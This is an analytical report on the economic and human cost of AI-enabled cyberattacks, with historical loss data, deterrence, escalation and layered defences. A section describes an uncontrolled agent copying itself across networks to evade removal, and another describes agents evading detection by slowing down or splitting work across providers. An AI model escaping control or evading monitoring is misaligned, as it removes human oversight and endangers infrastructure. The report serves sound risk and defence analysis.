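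Lloyd's also gives good reasons to doubt that the attack would work. *Counting the economic cost* explains that most payment companies run their own software, share few dependencies and routinely deal with corrupted data and outages, so one flaw would be unlikely to stop them all. An agent that could find a different flaw in each company would weaken this protection, but it would still have to succeed against some of the best-defended organisations in the economy at about the same time. Lloyd's acknowledges that such attacks "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

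### How to read the loss figures

The Lloyd's figure measures lost output, which is the difference between what the world would have produced without the attack and what it produces after it, added up over five years. Suppose an economy normally produces $100 billion a year, and an attack leaves it 3% short in the first year and 1% short in the second. It has lost $4 billion, even if it has fully recovered by the third year and nobody has paid for repairs. A repair bill measures what one victim spent, and that spending can even count towards output, because technicians produce something when they rebuild a network. Dividing $3.5 trillion by UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion would therefore not show how many times worse the payments attack would be.

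The JLR attack shows how far apart the measures can be for a single event:

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| JLR's direct costs | Nearly £260 million | Mostly response and recovery, without the profit on unbuilt cars |
| Fall in vehicle output, September 2025 | About £0.4 billion | One month's lost output across the industry, from all causes |
| Cyber Monitoring Centre estimate | £1.9 billion | Losses at JLR, its suppliers, dealers and local businesses |
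| Fall in JLR's annual profit before tax | About £2.5 billion | Everything that went wrong that year |

The first figure comes from the car magazine evo. The second is converted from statistics in ONS (2025), from Britain's statistics office, which reported that vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September and took 0.17 percentage points off monthly GDP of about £250 billion. The restructuring of commercial vehicle plants caused part of that fall. The last figure is the least useful measure of the attack, because American tariffs, competition in China and the end of older Jaguar models also reduced JLR's profit.

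The £1.9 billion is the best estimate of the national cost, but, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, it comes from modelling rather than from adding up 5,000 firms' accounts. Adding up their lost sales would overstate the cost because it counts parts twice. If a £60,000 car contains £40,000 of parts and neither is sold, the lost sales total £100,000, but the economy has lost at most £60,000 of production. Some buyers also waited for their cars, so some production may have been delayed rather than lost.

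Early estimates can also be too low. UnitedHealth first expected the Change Healthcare attack to cost it $1.6 billion in 2024, later raised its estimate to $2.9 billion, and finally reported $3.1 billion, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). None of those totals includes the losses of the hospitals and clinics that went unpaid.

### Who bears the loss

Large companies usually survive these attacks because they can borrow. UnitedHealth absorbed its $3.1 billion cost and also lent about $9 billion to healthcare providers, who had repaid half of it by the end of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. The loans show how much cash the stoppage had tied up, though they were not losses. JLR bore over half the national cost of its attack, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, and remained in business.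 By contrast, customers of NotPetya's victims bore about four-fifths of the estimated loss. A small supplier may lose far less money than UnitedHealth or JLR and still have to close.

Patients also suffer harm that does not appear in any company's accounts. The draft hospital study found a larger increase in deaths among Black patients, about 2.2 per 100, though estimates for smaller groups are less reliable. Rural patients may also be at particular risk, because the next hospital can be an hour away and their local hospital often has little money for security or recovery. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

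Insurance covers only a small part of the loss. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10 to 20% of large American companies' losses from the CrowdStrike failure, and smaller firms are less likely to be insured. Worldwide, companies paid just over $9 billion for cyber insurance in 2022. Ten years of premiums at that level would cover less than 3% of the loss in the Lloyd's payments scenario, so governments would have to decide which businesses to rescue.

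Poorer countries lose less in that scenario, even in proportion to their economies. Africa's loss of $41.6 billion is about 1.4% of its annual output, compared with nearly 4% for North America, because the model ties losses to online commerce and the size of the financial sector. Countries such as Kenya, where most adults rely on one mobile payment service, M-Pesa, could lose more than the regional average. A smaller percentage loss can also do more harm where households have few savings and the government cannot guarantee a £1.5 billion loan. Criminals who attacked Costa Rica's government in 2022 disabled tax and customs systems for weeks, and the new president declared a national emergency.

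## Why have such catastrophes been rare, and would autonomous agents change that?

No cyberattack has yet caused $100 billion in damage or killed thousands of people, because skilled attackers are scarce, victims can repair most of their computers, states fear retaliation, and criminals need victims who can pay. Agents are already easing the shortage of skill, so serious attacks will probably become more common. The other three limits should weaken less, so it is much less certain that a single attack will cause $100 billion in damage or thousands of deaths. Fear of retaliation and the need for profit would do little to restrain an agent that nobody controlled, but such an agent would first have to find enough computing power to keep running.

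### The record since 1998

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" between 1998 and 2024 in an updated version of the dataset described earlier. To qualify, an event had to affect many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together, the events cost about $356 billion over 27 years. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, according to the reinsurer Munich Re.

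| Period | Events | Total loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | $42 billion |
| 2005–2008 | 3 | $39 billion | $10 billion |
| 2009–2024 | 7 | $24 billion | $1.5 billion |

The fall in losses is probably much smaller than it looks in the table. If the figures for worms before 2005 are ten times too high, as Halstead and Righetti suspect, the yearly loss in the first period was about $4 billion. Some recent figures are probably too low. Johansmeyer uses $1.6 billion for the Change Healthcare attack, which eventually cost the company's owner $3.1 billion, and $1.7 billion for the CrowdStrike failure, less than a third of Parametrix's estimate for large American companies. Correcting these two figures would raise the recent average only to about $1.9 billion a year. The list also leaves out attacks on a single company, however expensive.

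Johansmeyer admits that he relied heavily on personal judgement to choose between published loss estimates. An example is MOVEit, a 2023 data theft that affected customers of a file-transfer program. Some estimates exceed $9 billion because they assume a fixed cost for every stolen record. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer points out that, by that method, one small reinsurer would have lost about $200 million, nearly 80% of its yearly life and health premiums, yet it announced no such loss. Insurance executives told him that $1 billion was more realistic.

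Four of the 24 events happened within 16 months in 2023 and 2024, compared with three in the previous 14 years. The four cost only $5.7 billion in total, and Johansmeyer concludes that the economy can easily absorb such losses. At that average cost, about 70 events would have to happen in one year to cause $100 billion in damage.

John Halstead made a similar argument in 2025, before he and Righetti published their study of worms. He told Transformer, for its article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that the base rate of damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things." He noted that even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, much less than NotPetya did.

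Disasters often follow a pattern in which events ten times as costly are ten times as rare. If cyber events do too, the seven that cost about $1 billion or more in 16 years imply 0.7 events of $10 billion or more over the same period. There was one, NotPetya. As a rough estimate, the same pattern implies one event of $100 billion or more about every 230 years, or a 2% chance in any five years.

That estimate depends on the assumed pattern, because the absence of a $100 billion attack is weak evidence by itself. Even if the chance of one had been 5% every year, there would have been a 25% chance of seeing none in 27 years. The past may also be a poor guide to a new technology. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that nobody has data on how people now use AI models, so "we might feel safer than we are." Her objection applies most to how often attacks happen, because the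 need for human labour has limited their number so far. Past attacks are better evidence of what happens after an attack succeeds, because victims will still have backups, paper records and technicians.

### Scarce labour and the war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the best test so far of what cyberattacks can do in a major war. Russia had one of the world's most capable hacking forces and knew Ukraine's networks well. David Cattler and Daniel Black wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Russia used more destructive software on the first day than the other cyber powers combined typically use in a year. Yet its most important success was the Viasat attack, which disrupted Ukrainian military communications only briefly. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that Russia's conventional weapons had done "multiple orders of magnitude more damage" than its cyberattacks.

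Ukraine did suffer some serious attacks later. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, some for days. Ukraine's security service blamed Russian military intelligence. The attack was one of the most disruptive of the war, but Kyivstar restored services within about a week and the front line did not move.

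Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, find a similar pattern in other conflicts. Cyberattacks helped Russia against Georgia in 2008, the United States against Islamic State in 2016, and the United States in Venezuela in 2026. In each case the attacker was much stronger than its opponent, and other forces decided the outcome.

The paper attributes the rarity of such catastrophes to human limits. Analysts can study only so many targets, a team can run only so many campaigns, and attackers need time to replace tools that defenders have learned to block. An attack designed for one network may also fail after a routine software update, whereas a missile damages whatever it hits. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls the result a trilemma, in which an attacker who wants more speed, damage or control usually has to give up some of the other two.

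Agents should ease this trilemma considerably. If an agent can study a network in hours, its owner can attack sooner without skipping the preparation that makes the attack effective. The Zero Energy results show that two earlier assessments are now out of date. In 2025 Halstead saw "a very high capability bar" to serious attacks, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told Transformer that the results of asking an AI to break into a network "aren't great."

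More labour would not have solved all of Russia's problems. Ukraine had years of experience and extensive help from Western governments and companies, and Russia coordinated its hackers poorly with its army. Russia also had missiles and cheap drones, which can do lasting damage to equipment such as transformers. Agents are therefore more likely to change conflicts in which the attacker wants to avoid open war.

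Cheaper labour also increases the number of possible attackers. Suppose that each year, one capable group in 10,000 tries to cause as much destruction as it can. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then about 5% with 500 capable groups and 86% with 20,000. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and an attempt may fail. But the restraint of a typical attacker is less reassuring when there are more attackers, because the danger comes from the least restrained ones.

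### Could attacks outpace repairs?

WannaCry reached about 150 countries and cost $4 billion by a common estimate. Hurricane Ian mainly hit Florida and the Carolinas in 2022, but cost around $100 billion. In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer (2024) attributes the difference to reversibility, meaning how easily people can undo the damage.

He compares two blackouts. The 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine cut off power to 230,000 people for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers in 2021, leaving 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. Multiplying the number of people affected by the days they were without power makes Ida's effect in Louisiana more than 130 times as large. Ukrainian engineers could restore power by closing switches, whereas crews in Louisiana had to rebuild the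 network first.

The argument that damage can be reversed is strong for lost computer time, but it does not apply to stolen secrets or deaths in hospitals. Recovery also depends on backups. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI might strike backup systems as well as the original target. He compared the possible effect to several nuclear bombs, which nothing in the record supports. His concern about backups is reasonable, however, as Maersk's narrow escape from NotPetya shows.

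Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could make temporary damage effectively permanent by attacking faster than victims can recover. They propose measuring this as the ratio between the speed of attack and the speed of recovery. A simple model shows why the ratio matters. Let N be the number of disabled machines, R the number that technicians can repair each day, and f the share of repaired machines that the attacker promptly disables again. Then:

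Days to recover = N ÷ (R × (1 − f))

An attacker can make a disaster much longer, without causing more damage at the start, by disabling machines again after they are repaired. Maersk reinstalled about 49,000 machines in ten days. At that rate, recovery would have taken 20 days if an agent had disabled half of the repaired machines again, and 100 days if it had disabled 90% of them. If it had disabled all of them, Maersk would never have recovered.

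An attacker would struggle to keep f high, though. Every new attack gives investigators more evidence, and a company can keep its repaired machines disconnected until it has fixed the weakness. Ukraine generally recovered quickly from Russia's repeated cyberattacks after 2022. An agent that kept finding new weaknesses might do better, but no published case shows one doing so while people were repairing the network. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which develops offensive AI agents, and so has some interest in such agents being seen as strategically important.

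The danger is greatest for organisations that are slow to repair their systems. A large bank can probably remove an intruder faster than the intruder can return. A rural water company with one IT employee may not be able to, and if agents attacked hundreds of such companies at once, they would all need the same outside specialists.

### Would states still hold back?

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that states understand the risks of attacking the United States directly. Chinese hackers have entered American infrastructure, but they are not publicly known to have used that access to cause serious damage. A government that blacked out an American city would have to expect sanctions, retaliatory cyberattacks or missile strikes.

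States also hold back because an attack may spread too far. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer says that fear of a weapon "on the loose" has led to considerable restraint, and he puts the total cost of catastrophes caused by states at $40 billion over 26 years. The costs of NotPetya, WannaCry and Yaha in his dataset add up to almost exactly that amount. Yaha, a 2003 worm from the conflict between India and Pakistan, accounts for $22 billion, based on a single estimate from Mi2g, the consultancy with the secret model. If that estimate is ten times too high, the total is about $20 billion.

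Fear may not be the main reason for the low total, because cyberattacks are also a poor way to force another country to do something. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyberattacks between rival states produced political concessions in only 4% of cases from 2000 to 2014, and those concessions usually came alongside sanctions or military threats. A state that proves it can switch off an enemy's power station gives the enemy a chance to find and remove the attacker's access. Agents don't solve this problem, so a government that wants to make threats will usually find missiles more useful.

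Agents could still weaken restraint in two ways. They make access to a network easier to replace, so a spy agency loses less if it uses that access for sabotage and is discovered. They also give more countries and criminal groups similar abilities, which makes responsibility easier to deny. This second effect may be modest. Experts who investigated the December 2025 attacks in Poland disagreed about which Russian group was responsible, but a government considering retaliation may only need to know that it was Russia.

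Those attacks also show that deterrence is already imperfect. Poland is a member of NATO, yet the attackers risked leaving people there without heat in winter. They may have expected a limited response because Poland and its allies did not want a war. Agents will probably lead to more attacks of this kind, which are serious for the victims but too small to justify military retaliation. An attack on the scale of GovAI's $100 billion blackout would be far more likely to provoke a war, so deterrence should remain strongest against attacks of that size, at least among governments that expect to survive the response.

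### Would criminals still want paying victims?

Criminals have a simpler reason to limit the damage. A bankrupt victim can't pay, and an attack that stops a country's fuel supply draws the attention of its government. DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, said afterwards that its goal was to make money, not to cause problems for society. Within days of the attack, it announced that it was shutting down.

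Agents do not remove this motive. They may even draw some gangs away from hospitals and pipelines, where the political risk is highest, by making small victims worth attacking. Total harm could still grow a great deal, since thousands of small firms might each lose a week's work.

The profit motive is less effective at preventing mistakes. A criminal may not know that a small software company supplies half the hospitals in a region, and has less time to find out if an agent is working through hundreds of targets. The profit motive also does nothing to restrain people who want destruction for its own sake, though until now few of them have had the skills of a professional gang.

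Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, expects even the most capable attackers to concentrate on one industry or a few targets. He told Axios that it would make no sense for them to use up their best resources on everything at once. This argument is good while those resources are scarce, but it weakens if an agent can produce new exploits with little effort, because using one no longer means giving up something that took months to develop.

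### Escalation by accident

The former officials and security experts Axios interviewed in February 2026 tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate catastrophic attack. Fear of retaliation does less to prevent accidental escalation, because neither government intends to start a war.

An attack on banks or hospitals would probably leave governments time to talk. No government treated even NotPetya as a reason for war. The greatest danger comes from an attack on military systems that carry both ordinary and nuclear communications. An agent might enter such a system to spy on troop movements, and the country that owns the system might think the agent was preparing to disable its nuclear weapons. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so American leaders would have very little time to find out what the intruder was doing.

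Agents raise this risk by making operations against military networks cheaper and therefore more common. Operators may also misjudge what their agents will do. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios that he worries about AI making leaders overconfident and bolder in a crisis. Diplomacy has also become less dependable. The United States and Russia expanded their crisis communications in 2013 to cover serious cyber incidents, but in 2024 the Kremlin said the two countries' hotline was not in use.

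No cyber operation is known to have brought two nuclear powers close to war. American commanders have described the cyber threat to their present nuclear control systems as fairly minimal, partly because much of the equipment is old and has few connections to other networks. Modernisation will add more. The probability of nuclear escalation is probably very low, though it can't be estimated well, and the number of deaths could be thousands of times higher than in any other case considered so far.

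### What 272 experts expected

Respondents to the largest recent survey on the subject were much more pessimistic than the historical record would suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 people recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

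The survey covered 24 kinds of risk from AI. For each one they knew about, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to rights and democracy on a similar scale. These are the average results for the category that includes cyberattacks:

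| Assumption | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks | 21% (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%) |
| They take practical, cost-effective measures | 12% |

When all the respondents chose the three risks that worried them most, 27% included this category, more than chose any other.

The result is much less informative about cyberattacks than it first appears, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about them separately. The category also includes AI-designed biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, so a respondent worried only about a pandemic could have given the same answer as one worried only about the power grid.

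The 21% is also about ten times the 2% estimated from the historical record for a single $100 billion cyberattack, but the two figures may measure different things. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because the damage from some risks already exceeded that amount every year. Some respondents may therefore have added up all the damage over five years, in which case many ordinary attacks costing a total of $20 billion a year would reach the threshold.

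The respondents were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than the best forecasters do. But the survey ended before AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, so the same people might give higher figures today. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread among specialists and that they think ordinary precautions would help a lot, but weak evidence that the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is anywhere near one in five.

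### An agent that nobody controls

Threats of punishment don't deter an agent that nobody controls, and such an agent needs money only to pay for what it runs on. It also needs electricity and working networks, so an agent trying to survive would have some reason not to destroy them. But an agent that a state had built to attack power stations might keep attacking them anyway.

Dubber and Lazar argued in June 2025 that copying would make such an agent extremely hard to remove. Defenders could easily switch off a single copy in one data centre, but if copies were running on many networks in different countries, they would have to find all of them and could never be sure they had. The paper suggests that full removal might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

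Conficker, an older malicious program, partly supports this argument. It was still on hundreds of thousands of computers ten years after its release, but it was doing little harm by then, so defenders can make a threat manageable without removing every copy. Conficker could also run on almost any old Windows computer, whereas a capable AI model cannot.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous systems are too brittle to work for long without human help. They reply that software can interpret computer networks much more easily than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did over $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt at all. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those worms had one simple task and did most of their damage within days. Better evidence since then has made brittleness a much less convincing reason to dismiss the danger.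 For example, OpenAI's agents worked on their own for weeks before the Hugging Face incident.

Another objection is that defenders would notice something as large as an AI model moving between networks. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that well-known companies did not detect promptly. These cases show that large transfers can go unnoticed, but a working agent has to keep using somebody's hardware after the transfer ends, which could give defenders more time to notice it.

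In their last reply, on an international ban, they argue that cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, that inspectors could not easily verify compliance, and that leaked software spreads in a way that uranium does not. A ban might also make defenders complacent. These are good reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but one could still be useful if it persuaded some governments not to build such agents, since each additional programme adds to the chance that an agent escapes.

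The need for computing power is a more serious difficulty. Suppose one copy of a capable model needs a server with eight AI chips, each rented for $3 an hour. The server would cost about $210,000 a year, and a hundred of them would cost $21 million. An agent could steal the capacity instead, but the owners would lose the use of expensive machines and have a strong reason to investigate. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running one model across many distant machines makes it slow and unreliable, but they call this an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. They may be right, but their argument that the agent would be nearly impossible to remove depends on this prediction.

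According to the early-2026 forecast of when HACCAs would arrive, early systems would be unlikely to sustain themselves after escaping, because they would have to obtain computing power, stay focused on their own goals for months, and resist several governments and companies trying to shut them down. But the forecast also warned that the shift to self-sustaining systems might be hard to see coming.

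Both positions fit a simple model from the study of epidemics, in which the outcome depends on how many new copies each copy establishes before defenders remove it. Suppose that a copy needs five weeks to establish another, and that defenders take four weeks on average to remove one. Each copy would then establish 0.8 new copies on average, and a hundred escaped copies would produce about 400 more before dying out. If defenders took six weeks, each copy would establish 1.2 new ones and the population would keep growing. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

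For now, the most capable models probably average well below one successor each, because they need so much hardware. Smaller models need less, but they fail more often when they try to copy themselves. Both limits are weakening as models become more efficient, so the cautious view is more convincing for the next year or two than for the early 2030s.

The first serious case may come from outside the leading laboratories and militaries. Nakasone described to Axios a scenario in which a group outside government loses control of its agents while using a model that isn't the most advanced. He thought the attack would probably hit something poorly protected, such as water or food supplies. Such a group might have no reliable way to stop its agents and good reason not to report the escape, which would give copies of the agents more time to spread before anyone began to remove them.

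## What would prevent or contain such an attack?

Several measures together could make most attacks fail or keep them small, though no single one would stop a capable agent. The most dependable are ordinary: installing patches quickly, dividing networks into separate parts and cutting off an intruder within minutes. Restrictions on AI models also help, mainly by giving defenders a few extra months.

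Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) sort the measures into four layers. "Delay" slows the spread of capable systems to attackers, "defend" makes targets harder to break into, "detect" finds agents at work, and "disrupt" stops them or raises their costs. The layers depend on each other. Delay helps little unless people use the extra months to fix software, and an attack has to be detected before anyone can disrupt it.

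### Delay: safeguards and staged access

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse requests for help with attacks, watch how customers use it and close the accounts of those who misuse it. These measures reduce all the harms described so far, but mostly those caused by less skilled attackers. Their record is mixed. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Chinese spying campaign and warned the targets within about ten days, but its safeguards had not prevented the campaign, and the group had already stolen data.

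The developer pays for the monitoring and loses some sales. The safeguards also hinder honest security researchers, because a request to find a flaw and fix it looks much like a request to find one and exploit it. Respondents to the worm survey by Halstead and Righetti raised this problem, and thought that sophisticated attackers would get past the safeguards anyway.

Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use or refuse requests. The developer can only limit what the model learns before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and made downloadable on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model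 had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

This is probably because hacking depends heavily on a general ability to read and write software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with a copy of the model could also train it on the missing material. Filtering is still worth doing, as one of the few safeguards that have any effect after release, but it doesn't make a strong programming model safe to give to everyone.

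Another approach is to let defenders use a new model before attackers can. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about a similar policy, in which four large software companies and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted model first. After four months, anyone can download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would make a $10 billion worm less likely than immediate release. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the effect, and several doubted that four months was enough, because defenders have so much software to check and fix. Some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

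A rough calculation supports the doubters. Suppose early users get the model four months before everyone else and find flaws at a steady rate, and each flaw takes a month to patch. If nearly all owners install a patch within two weeks, the flaws found in the first two and a half months, about 60% of the total, are mostly gone by the time everyone has the model. If installation takes three months, almost none are. Defenders with access to the best closed models already get a head start of about this length, because downloadable models take several months to catch up.

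The theft of a model would end the head start early. Many respondents worried that a capable group would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. The largest models take up terabytes, so a data centre could stretch a theft from days to months by capping the amount of data that leaves it. The software that turns a model into a working agent is far smaller, so it is much harder to protect this way.

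### Defend: finding, fixing and installing

To remove a flaw, somebody has to find it, the software's maker has to write a patch, and the owners have to install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what it fixes. AI has made this much faster. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Claude Mythos produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recent Windows flaws, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out.

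Installing patches is far slower. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical, actively exploited flaws, while attackers started using new flaws after about five days. Halstead and Righetti are more optimistic about widely used software, and guess that 90% of users now install a patch within two weeks to three months. In a 2021 emergency involving Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners patched 80% of servers within ten days.

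If owners patch the same fraction of the remaining unpatched machines each day, the share still exposed when attackers are ready is 2^(−t/h), where t is the number of days since the patch came out and h is the number of days it takes to patch half the machines. For Exchange, h was about 4.3 days.

| Speed of installation | Exposed if attackers need 30 days | If they need 5 days | If they need 1 day |
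|---|---|---|---|
| Half in 55 days (Verizon) | 69% | 94% | 99% |
| Half in 4.3 days (Exchange) | 1% | 45% | 85% |

The formula underestimates how many owners patch late, since nearly 8% of Exchange servers were still unpatched after 23 days, about three times as many as it predicts. But it shows that faster attackers add the most risk for organisations that patch within a week or two, because slower ones were already exposed. Organisations that patch that quickly used to be fairly safe, but they no longer are against an attacker who needs only a day.

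The best recent example of the race between fixes and attacks came in October 2026. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers published emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

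Defenders seem to have won at least the first five days, though that is too short a time to rule out quiet break-ins that victims will discover later. Defenders also had several advantages. Honest people found the flaws, and if attackers had found them first, there would have been no patch to install. The publicity made everyone hurry. A website can also restrict its visitors for a day without hurting anyone, while a hospital can't safely restrict access to its patient records.

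That is the strongest argument for using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers do. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, autonomous systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 68%, at an average of $152 and 45 minutes per task. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but Claude Opus 4.6 also found 14 serious flaws in real software during two weeks of work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. That is about a fifth as many serious flaws as Mozilla had fixed in the previous year.

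Software companies can afford such audits, but many widely shared programs depend on volunteers, who may receive a hundred AI-written reports and have no time to check them. Somebody also has to test each patch, because a faulty one can crash the machines it was supposed to protect, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

### Device laws

Patching does little for a camera whose maker has stopped issuing updates. The market is unlikely to fix this by itself, because neither the buyer nor the maker suffers much when a botnet uses the camera to attack someone else.

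The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to sell connected products with secure settings and no known exploitable flaws, and to provide security updates for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are using, sending a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices since 2024.

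These rules should reduce botnets more than any other harm, since most botnets grow by exploiting weak passwords and old flaws. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost industry up to €29 billion and that companies would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year on incidents. Buyers will presumably pay much of the compliance cost through higher prices. The savings are a forecast by the Commission, which proposed the law, but the law would be worthwhile even if they were a tenth as large.

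Its main weakness is that most of the duties don't cover products already on the market. If devices last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year, only about 30% of those in use at the end of 2030 will have been sold under the full rules. The law also can't secure patches from a manufacturer that has gone bankrupt, and botnets can attack Europe from devices sold elsewhere.

### Dividing the network

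Segmentation means dividing a network so that a computer in one part can reach other parts only where its work requires it. It separates office computers from those that run physical equipment and limits how far a wiper or ransomware can spread, but it doesn't prevent the initial break-in. NotPetya entered Maersk through a single computer in Ukraine, and better barriers between that office and the rest of Maersk might have saved most of the company's PCs.

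Agents weaken this protection somewhat. A worm tries the same few methods at every barrier, while an agent can look for a password or a badly configured connection that lets it through. GPT-6.2 Astra got past the defences of the Zero Energy network in every completed run. But each barrier slows the attacker and creates more activity for defenders to notice, which helps a great deal if somebody is monitoring the network.

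For owners, the main burdens of segmentation are staff time and inconvenience. It often fails because people make exceptions and then forget about them. For example, they may connect a factory's controls to the office network so that a manager can see production figures.

CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) recommends segmentation and other long-established measures. These include taking unnecessary systems off the public internet, giving each account only the access it needs, and requiring a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture. These measures remain useful because the new attack tools rely on familiar weaknesses, as Britain's NCSC also found.

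In its notice of 5 December, the FBI departs from the usual advice by telling organisations to rank flaws by the access they could give an attacker, and not just by standard severity scores (CircleID, *FBI Calls for Faster Cyber Defenses as AI Accelerates Attacks*). An agent can combine several minor weaknesses until it controls an important system. A company that fixes only the flaws with high scores may leave all of those weaknesses open.

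### Detect: noticing an agent in time

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that detection deserves priority because so much else depends on it, and that even modest improvements could sharply reduce attackers' success. For example, the attack in AISI's Last Ones test has 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 2% chance of noticing each step, the attacker would finish unnoticed about half the time. With a 5% chance per step, that would fall to 19% of the time, and with a 10% chance, to 3%. In practice the steps aren't independent, since an agent that has switched off a network's alarms may face no further risk of being noticed, but small improvements in detection still add up over a long attack.

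Today's agents are often easy to notice. According to Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, attackers who use the new tools give up stealth for speed. CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and for security software that has stopped working, and to keep activity logs on a separate system where an intruder can't alter them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect detection to get harder. An agent could vary its behaviour, work slowly enough to avoid triggering alarms, or blend in with the legitimate AI agents that companies now run on their own networks. It could also divide its work among several AI providers so that none of them sees enough to recognise an attack. Both accounts can be right, because attackers have little reason to hide while speed works. If better detection forces them to slow down, they lose part of what makes agents useful, and defenders gain time.

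One of the tools the paper proposes is a digital identity that legitimate agents could carry and a power company or hospital could verify. An attacker's agent wouldn't have one, which would make it suspicious. The identity would need cryptographic proof rather than a simple label, because attackers already rename their tools with words such as "authorized", according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. It would help only if most honest agents had it.

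Honeypots are decoy systems that no honest user has a reason to touch. In a 2025 experiment by Singer and colleagues, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. The decoy servers in the PHP case gave defenders early evidence that attacks had begun. More capable agents may learn to recognise decoys, but checking every machine would slow them down.

Defenders will also need AI to sort through alerts, and a way to combine what different companies detect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange through which AI developers, cloud companies and others would share signs of attacks, though companies may hesitate to give competitors and governments information about their customers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect governments and philanthropists to pay for much of the research, and they acknowledge that almost nothing is known yet about how to recognise these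 agents. None of the proposals has yet been shown to work against capable agents in real networks.

### Disrupt: stopping an agent at machine speed

Detecting an attack helps only if somebody acts before it succeeds. The fastest Zero Energy run took a little over five hours, so an alert raised at midnight and read at nine in the morning could be useless. The FBI therefore wants basic containment to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. Software would cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines as soon as it detected an intrusion. The FBI's notice, issued after the campaigns described earlier, also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones, so that a stolen credential soon stops working.

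Both agencies call AI "super intelligence" in these documents. Skinner attributes the term to an executive order, so its use doesn't mean the attackers have unusually powerful systems.

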